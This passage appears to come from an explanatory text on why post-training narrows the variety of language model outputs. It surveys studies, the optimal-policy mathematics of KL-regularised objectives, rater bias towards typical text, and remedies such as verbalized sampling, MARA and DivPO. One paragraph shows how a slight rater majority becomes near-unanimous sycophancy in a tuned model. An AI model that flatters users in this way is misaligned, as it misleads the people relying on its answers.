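Repeated attempts help only if the model's answers differ. Variety also matters when there is no single right answer, as when someone wants ten names for a shop, or when thousands of people ask the same model for a story. A common complaint about RLHF is that tuned models keep writing the same thing, and testing this claim requires deciding what counts as the same.

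### Kinds of diversity

Diversity for one prompt is how much a model's answers to that prompt differ, and diversity across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. A model that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru has diversity only across prompts. A model that writes every poem in cheerful rhyming couplets may produce new lines each time, but its poems on different subjects sound alike.

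Answers can differ in wording, in meaning or in logical content. Suppose someone asks two models several times whether a town should build a swimming pool. The first model answers "Yes, go ahead", "A pool would be money well spent" and "I'm in favour", which share almost no words but give the same advice. The second answers "The town should build the pool" and "The town should not build the pool", which differ by one word but contradict each other. The first model's answers vary more in wording but less in logical content than the second's.

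Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, use a separate measure for each of these. For wording, they count the distinct runs of one to five words in a set of answers and correct for length. For meaning, a program called an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 for texts that mean much the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. For logical content, another model checks whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other, and contradictions raise the score. Each measure D can then be applied in two ways:

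diversity for one prompt = average over prompts of D(all answers to that prompt)

diversity across prompts = D(one answer to each prompt)

### The text-davinci dispute

The link between RLHF and mode collapse began with a mistake about how a model had been trained. In 2022, a pseudonymous author called janus published a forum post, "Mysteries of mode collapse", about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas an even choice would give each number a probability of just under 1 per cent. The older davinci model's answers were less concentrated, and janus speculated that RLHF was partly responsible for the difference.

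OpenAI had said little about how it trained text-davinci-002. It later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples without using RLHF. By then, other writers had repeated the supposed connection between RLHF and lost diversity.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The RLHF model did not collapse on 97 when asked for a random number. The reply also measured the entropy of the chosen number on four prompts, two from janus and two that imitated a computer session printing a random number. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. Another test used janus's prompt for a story about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed that a chatbot was sentient. In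 janus's examples the narrator kept leaving, but someone also left in six of ten continuations by the older davinci model. That test used a temperature of 0.3, which would make any likely ending more frequent.

Asking a model for a random number is a good test in that the ideal distribution is known and any strong favourite is a fault. However, it tests only the choice of a single number. One commenter objected that a model can have many options at every word and still always reach the same ending, as in a known case where every story ended in a wedding party. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's. This was a personal impression, but it concerned the kind of writing that users complain about.

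Neither set of prompts could isolate the effect of RLHF, because nobody outside OpenAI had the version of text-davinci-003 from just before that stage. janus's results show that a model can collapse without RLHF, while those in the reply show that an RLHF model can avoid that particular collapse. The reply's author accepted that the original observations were real. After GPT-4 was released, he or she added that the model's loss of calibration was a case of RLHF lowering entropy.

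### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the forum dispute lacked. They fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and applied RLHF to the SFT model. For a second task, instruction following, they used existing SFT and RLHF models built on the same base. They repeated the summarisation experiments with five sizes of OPT, another family of base models.

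GPT-4 judged RLHF's answers better than SFT's on both tasks, for inputs like those in training and for unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for the summarisation models. On the news articles, the quality of both models fell by similar amounts. On the hardest instructions, which contained several steps that built on one another, RLHF's quality fell less than SFT's. The finding that RLHF "generalises better" is therefore firm if it means better results on new inputs, but less firm if it means a smaller drop in quality.

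To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT, though a measure of logical diversity showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries also varied less across posts, but this drop was much smaller.

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model selects one. The selected summaries were at least about as varied across posts in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. The reward model's preferences alone therefore do not explain the loss of diversity across posts, and something in the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and their diversity for each post, although it might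 be expected to preserve the SFT model's variety.

The experiment measures how much diversity RLHF removed from an SFT model, but not how much SFT had already removed from the base model. It also used short summaries. In early tests of the instruction-following models, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect that their measures work better on short texts, and that RLHF answers distort the comparison because they are longer.

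### Where newer recipes lose diversity

Later researchers attributed the loss of diversity to different stages. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the stage that trains on rewards. Others attributed it to DPO in storytelling and to SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues argue that this earlier work did not separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

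One study compared three training routes for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The Think route teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million solutions written by only two other models. The Instruct route started from the Think model after SFT and trained it on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources. Both routes then went through DPO and RLVR. The third route, RL-Zero, applied RLVR directly to the base model.

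Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming and stories. The table gives the average change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

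On the Think route, SFT caused nearly all of the loss. DPO looks almost harmless there, probably because the model had little diversity left to lose. On the Instruct route, the second round of SFT restored part of the diversity that the first had removed, and DPO then cut it again. The two routes also used different preference pairs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the SFT data. Even so, the results are a good reason not to expect the same stage to be responsible in every model.

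None of these routes includes RLHF, so they show that a model can lose most of its variety without it. They also show that reinforcement learning need not remove much. The RL-Zero versions kept their variety but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model.

Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning moved in opposite directions, so a reader who looks only at vocabulary could conclude that tuning makes a model more diverse. When the models wrote stories, the Think route raised the diversity score for wording from 0.23 to 0.80 and lowered the score for meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's low wording score may partly reflect its tendency to repeat itself. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a similar pattern across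 different prompts. Instruction-tuned models in that study used more varied words than their base models but expressed less varied meanings.

### Variety that consists of mistakes

Some of the lost diversity was never useful. Suppose a base model answers a mathematics problem 16 times, giving eight correct answers and making eight different mistakes. If training removes the mistakes, measured diversity falls, although the model may still produce as many correct solutions as before.

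To estimate how much of the lost diversity was useful, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. About 83 per cent of the loss remained on IFEval (a test of following exact instructions), 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, and 38 per cent on one programming test, but less than 10 per cent on another, HumanEval. Whether tuning mainly removes useful variety or errors therefore depends on the task.

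Majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one, helps little when a model's answers are nearly all the same. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the finished Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93 per cent of the time, so it had little room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for all the models because the most common answer was often the misconception.

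Stories have no correct answer to filter by. Both finished models lost about 63 per cent of their diversity of meaning, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The change would probably please someone reading a single story, but an editor reading a thousand of them would notice the similarities.

When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, diversity of meaning stayed about the same on nearly all tasks, although accuracy fell by 18 to 32 points on the mathematics and programming tests for which they report the drop. This suggests that the loss of diversity comes from the models' weights, not from reasoning before answering.

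### The branching factor

The measures so far compare finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead examine the probabilities from which a program draws each token. They estimate how many plausible next tokens a model has to choose from, on average, and call this number the branching factor:

B = exp( H / N )

B is exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. The exponential converts the entropy per token into an equivalent number of equally likely options. If a model chose evenly among four tokens at each step, B would be 4. If it always faced three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, B would be about 2.5, because the third option is rarely chosen. With probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 per cent, B would be about 1.2, meaning the model has almost no choice.

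Computing H exactly would require going through every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled answers per prompt. They compared base and tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks. Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. The reduction was largest in the opening tokens, where it could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2.

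Differences at each token multiply. If the base model had the equivalent of 12 equally likely choices per token and the tuned model had 1.2, then over five tokens the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings (12⁵) and the tuned model about two and a half (1.2⁵). Changing the sampling settings often has little effect on a tuned model because there are few alternatives to add or remove.

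The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even in base models, because each sentence limits what can sensibly follow. A tuned model starts with fewer options, so its answer is settled earlier. Yang and colleagues found that giving a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model made its branching factor drop quickly. They think this suggests that tuning mostly steers a model toward predictable continuations that the base model could already produce, much as the URIAL prompt drew assistant-like answers from base models.

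That experiment also suggests that the fall from 12 to 1.2 is an imperfect measure of lost creativity. A base model may not continue a question with an answer, so some of its twelve options may belong to other kinds of document, which nobody asking a question would want. The calculation ignores the least likely tokens, which together hold up to a tenth of the probability, so it cannot show whether tuning removed rare but interesting continuations. The comparison also does not separate the effects of SFT and preference training.

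### Similarity within and between models

If tuning makes each model repeat itself, it might also make different models more alike. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and selected 100, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request at a temperature of 1.

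When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of requests. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers overlapped word for word, and two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

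These numbers do not show that tuning made the models alike, because the main comparison includes only tuned models, and their base versions might have been just as similar. Models from different companies are trained on overlapping web text, and some may also have been trained on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes.

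The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that random pairs are a weak baseline because they answer different questions. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a language and a chat style even when their ideas have nothing in common. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.7 is not evidence that they do.

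They also examined the metaphor about time, the original study's most prominent example. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent used the river, about 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. This is more concentrated than an even split between two groups, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a base model trained on human writing might do the same. Only a comparison with people could show whether the models overuse the image.

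*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a human comparison, although with different prompts and models. The study used 390 prompts in 13 languages. Volunteers wrote about three answers to each prompt, and each of 23 open models generated 50. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

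The fairest of these comparisons is between different models and different people, since nobody asked one person to answer the same prompt 50 times. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every one of the 13 languages except Basque. The models' answers were also about four times as long, but when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in diversity between one model's answers and different people's answers hardly changed. They speculate that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers because their developers had aligned them less heavily. Comparing finished models from different developers can't test this, because the models also differ in their pretraining.

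### Why one similarity score misleads

Most of these results rely on embedding similarity, which measures how alike two texts are with a single number. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared this number with human ratings of 90 pairs of answers. Its correlation with ratings of similarity in meaning was 0.42, while a method that used the same embedding model but matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with ratings of similarity in form, such as length and layout, which is too small to distinguish from chance with so few pairs. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

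Qiu and colleagues then used 25 measures to compare 18 models on 279 open-ended requests. They turned every measure into a distance D, so that larger values mean greater differences, and calculated how close different models come to the similarity found within a single model:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 if answers from different models differ no more than answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers to different requests. The table shows five of the measures.

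| Measure | Distance within a model | Distance between models | Distance between random answers | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the whole answer (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared runs of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

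The models look almost interchangeable on the embedding measure, but they are easy to tell apart by their choice of words, headings and openings. Even the first row's high value of N is partly due to the random baseline, which has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Answers to unrelated requests are so far apart in meaning that any two answers to the same request look close. The raw distance between answers from different models is still about 1.7 times the distance between answers from the same model.

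The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0 per cent, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6 per cent. Models also came to differ far more in how they end their answers. Results within each model were more consistent, with answers becoming more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The newer models differ from the older ones in size and design as well as in training, so the cause of these trends is unclear.

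Qiu and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause by tracking two post-training recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, stage by stage. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The answers also became more alike in wording and sentence-by-sentence meaning. But the models' use of headings and their types of opening and closing became distinctive during SFT and more so by the end of RLVR. This is direct evidence that models can become more alike in content during preference training, but it comes from only two models. The Allen Institute for AI developed both recipes, so similar preference data may account for part of the convergence.

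## Why preference training narrows output

Two explanations for the loss of variety are specific to preference training. The first is that the RLHF objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The second is that raters tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward favours answers the model was already likely to give. Neither explains the variety lost during SFT, which uses no preferences.

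### The best policy under the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the reward and the KL penalty combine into one sum over the possible answers y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

To find the best π, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

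Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same for every π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. Therefore, π* is the best policy (reinforcement learning's term for a model's probabilities over answers). DPO has the same target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of this kind of training as matching a target distribution rather than maximising a reward with a penalty.

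The table gives the reference probabilities and rewards for four answers to one prompt. At β = 0.1, answer A's probability of 0.40 is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,026, which gives 8,811. The same calculation gives 6,608 for B, 596 for C and 15 for D. Dividing each figure by their total, about 16,030, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
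|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.433 | 0.550 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.325 | 0.412 | 0.429 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 0.0000000006 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.001 | below 10⁻²² |

A and B have equal rewards, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 4 to 3 whatever the value of β. C starts out half as likely as A and has a reward only 0.2 lower, but at β = 0.1, A is about 15 times as likely as C.

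The formula also gives the size of the effect described earlier for sycophancy, where a slight majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and 55 per cent of raters prefer one of them, which puts its reward about 0.2 points higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives the two answers in the ratio 55 to 45, matching the raters. The ratio rises to about 88 to 12 at β = 0.1 and about 500 million to one at β = 0.01.

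### The argument that the objective favours collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that diversity can collapse even with unlimited compute, good data and perfect optimisation, because under common settings the best policy itself concentrates on very few answers. They consider a policy diverse if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and they describe two ways in which the objective fails to meet this standard.

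The first is a weak KL penalty combined with varied rewards. They give β = 0.001 as a commonly used value for the penalty's weight. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The second is equal rewards, as in RLVR, where every correct answer usually scores 1. Correct answers then keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a correct method that was a thousand times rarer than another stays that rare relative to it.

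Only the first of these is a loss of variety in the usual sense. In the second, every correct answer becomes more likely. In the table, for example, B rises from 0.30 to 0.412. The objective does not remove rare good answers, though it fails to promote them. GX-Chen and colleagues' standard is therefore stricter than keeping the base model's range of good answers.

Raising β is an imperfect remedy because it also brings back bad answers. At β = 1, the worst answer in the table still has a probability of 6.6 per cent. When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which of them the model prefers. The two are equally likely at

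β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log reference probability)

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the policy's preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

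Another view is that the type of divergence causes the collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternatives to the standard KL penalty that could prevent collapse in RLVR. One candidate is the KL divergence with its two arguments swapped, which heavily penalizes the model for dropping answers that the reference model often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues find that this version has a different optimal policy, but that this policy can also concentrate on a single region of high reward. Equally rewarded answers again keep the ratio they had under the reference model, so swapping the arguments does not by itself prevent collapse.

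### Whether a tiny probability is enough

The formula also supports an argument against collapse. Multiplying a positive reference probability by an exponential never gives zero, so at any positive β the best policy gives every answer some probability. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a model to write deliberately flawed reasoning steps, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in its objective. They argue that this model cannot collapse because every action keeps a nonzero probability.

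The mathematics is right, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, answer C has a probability of about six in ten billion. A service that answered the same prompt a million times a day would produce C once every four or five years. Even models that constantly repeat themselves give nearly every possible text some positive probability. If any positive probability counted as diversity, almost no language model could collapse, and "collapse" would no longer describe what users complain about.

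### Training may not reach the best policy

The formula describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. Instead, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model had favoured. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced diversity, which is also the opposite of what the formula predicts.

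Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. They consider a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each answer and no KL penalty. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

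d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

In the four-answer example, the average reward at the start is 0.91, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.09. But A's term is 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036 and B's is 0.30 × 0.09 = 0.027. Although the two answers are equally good, A's probability grows faster because the model produces A more often and so reinforces it more often. The difference increases as A becomes more common.

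Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, but their account leaves out an effect that slows it down. As the worse answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of A and B approach zero, so A and B drift apart more and more slowly. A KL penalty would also pull the ratio back towards its original value. The account is a good explanation of why equally good answers drift apart early in training, but a less complete one of how far they drift in ordinary RLHF.

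Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often that answer appears among the current samples. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. On a grid with four equally good destinations, the standard algorithm sent most attempts to one of them, while the corrected version reached all four. The correction may also make poor answers more common. In the earlier example, the four answers would have probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, so D, the worst answer, would appear more often than it did in the reference model. For stories, which almost never repeat word for word, someone would also have to decide which ones count as the same answer.

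Dymetman explains that RLVR without a KL penalty rewards a model equally whether it gives a variety of correct answers or always the same one. With a penalty, as its weight β falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It would always be correct and keep all of the base model's variety among correct answers, but a real model may be unable to represent it.

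His example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of these about 35 per cent of the time. The model in training chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last symbol to the first. It can still produce a correct sequence by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, it gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 combined, and at β = 0.1, it gave the same share to 000 alone. The filtered model has about as much variety as seven equally likely sequences.

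Part of this narrowing is unavoidable. Since the model chooses the last symbol based on the middle one, it can be right every time only if it uses at most three sequences. But it could have kept all three, which would have scored slightly higher on the objective than keeping one, because a mixture in the base model's proportions stays closer to the base. The drop from three sequences to one is therefore a failure of the optimisation. Dymetman found a similar collapse at small β in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, and he attributes it to the steep early pull towards correct answers.

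Dymetman also looked for more varied policies that the restricted model could have learned. One was much closer to the filtered model by a standard measure, but only about 39 per cent of its sequences were correct. For a model with this limitation, more variety can mean many more errors. He calls his general argument a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee, and it is still unknown whether large language models have the same limitation to a serious degree.

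### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the reward itself is biased towards typical answers. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. A rater with these tendencies will often choose the more conventional of two equally good jokes, and a reward model that fits such choices perfectly will learn the same bias.

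To model this, they split the reward into an answer's true value and a bonus for being typical, measured by its log-probability under the reference model:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The weight α sets the strength of the bias. They also include random noise in the ratings, which does not affect the argument. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y) / β )

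The bias raises every reference probability to a power greater than one. If α equals β, the power is 2. Suppose the four answers from the earlier example are equally good. Squaring 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and rescaling gives 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033. A goes from four times as likely as D to 16 times as likely. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect.

The two causes reinforce each other, because a weak KL penalty magnifies the bias as well as real differences in quality. With α at 0.1, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the power from 2 to 11. A would then be about 24 times as likely as B, even though the reference model produces them in a 4 to 3 ratio.

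Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also received the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, and chance is very unlikely to produce either result.

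The experiment supports a link between typicality and approval, but its estimates may overstate the bias because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. For example, a garbled sentence is improbable, but a rater can mark it down for being unhelpful without being biased towards the familiar. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for the power. They are based on the average log-probability per token and the scale of the helpfulness ratings, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the scale of the training reward.

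If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that the mechanisms by which preference data reduces diversity persist as the dataset grows. Developers would have to change whom they ask, what they ask, or how they use the answers.

### Asking for several answers at once

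Each explanation suggests a remedy that helps to test it. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after its method, which needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee five times, a user asks once for five jokes with their probabilities. This should produce more variety, because a typical set of five jokes contains different ones, while the most typical single joke is the same each time.

The researchers tested this on poems, stories and jokes with commercial and open models, and collected 30 answers per prompt. The table shows how much the answers differ in meaning, measured with embeddings on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last row, the model reasons about the request before it writes the list.

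| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Human ratings moved in the same direction. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes averaged 1.83 with the ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model wrote a list, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

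Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. For jokes, the list alone accounts for 28.8 of the 32.5 points gained by asking for five answers with probabilities, and for poems and stories it accounts for roughly 60 to 65 per cent. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities, concluding that the method performs about the same as simply asking for many answers, or worse. It measured how much of a question's set of possible answers a model covered in up to 1,000 attempts. With 100 answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a simple request for many answers covered 92.4 per cent, and also asking for probabilities raised this to 93.8 per cent. With GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent when probabilities were included.

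Asking for a list of answers lowers their quality, at least with the simplest prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the basic prompt with probabilities lowered an AI judge's scores by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones. Adding a reasoning step nearly removed the loss for smaller models and produced a gain of 1.6 points for larger ones. Very long lists also reduced quality, so the researchers usually asked for five answers at a time.

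The added variety can make generated training data more useful. GPT-4.1 wrote sets of 1,000 competition mathematics problems under each kind of prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. The model averaged 27.2 per cent on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Its average fell to 26.1 per cent after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 30.5 per cent with problems written in lists and 32.7 per cent with lists that included probabilities.

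These results show that a tuned model can still produce many answers it rarely gives to an ordinary request. The researchers estimate that their method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The results do not show that raters caused the narrowing. Asking for a list would help whatever the cause, because the model can see the answers it has already written and avoid repeating them. The method also increased variety in models that had been through SFT but not yet through RLHF, the stage that trains on raters' preferences.

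### Changing the reward

A more direct test is to change the objective and see whether variety returns. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), gives rare good answers a bonus that exactly cancels their lower reference probability. The developers choose a threshold for a good answer, and the program picks the good answer z with the highest reference probability as an anchor. Every good answer y then receives the reward

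R(z) + β · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

Answers below the threshold keep their old reward. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1.0, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1.0 to about 1.03. That small change gives A and B a probability of 0.483 each. With a threshold of 0.8, A, B and C each have a probability of about a third. C's original reward is lower than the others', so developers decide how much quality to give up for variety when they choose the threshold.

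In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. MARA changed only the reward, so this is strong evidence that the objective contributed to the collapse.

The results for open-ended questions are more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its responses, and tested it on a separate set of creative prompts. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One MARA row uses the ordinary KL penalty, and the other uses the KL penalty with its arguments swapped. A different reward model, not used in training, produced the rewards in the table.

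| Model | Reward | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward, the variety in wording and the number of distinct kinds of answer. But variety in meaning, as measured by embeddings, stayed well below its starting value and was no better than with the standard algorithms. This may be because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of ideas. If a model can express one idea in a thousand good ways and another in only ten, making every text equally likely still makes the first idea a hundred times as likely as the second.

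A test on drug design showed a similar pattern. For one task and quality threshold, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But its molecules formed fewer structurally distinct groups by one measure, 59 compared with 67.

### Choosing different preference pairs

Developers can also leave the training objective unchanged and choose different examples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues did this with DPO in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). In a common form of DPO, the model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and training contrasts the best with the worst. Their method, DivPO, instead contrasts the most unusual high-scoring answer with the most common low-scoring one. The developers decide how far below the best score an answer may fall and still count as high-scoring.

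If the cut-off for a good answer is 0.8, then A, B and C all qualify from the earlier set of four, and DivPO selects C because it is the least likely of the three. The model therefore learns to prefer an answer with a slightly lower reward than A or B. A stricter cut-off avoids this but leaves fewer unusual answers to choose from.

Lanchantin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an already tuned model. When asked to invent a random person with a name, birthplace and occupation, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. DivPO increased the variety of these details by up to 30 per cent over the starting model, and by up to 46 per cent over DPO when both methods generated new answers during training. In that comparison with DPO, its outputs also received better quality scores.

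On a second task, in which models listed five keywords for a story with a given title, the researchers report a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity" with win rates similar to those of standard methods. Keywords made diversity easy to measure, but the result leaves open whether the plots or styles of full stories would vary more. On the persona task, the researchers had to add ordinary pairs of valid and invalid outputs to prevent quality from falling, which suggests that rewarding rarity alone would have done some harm.

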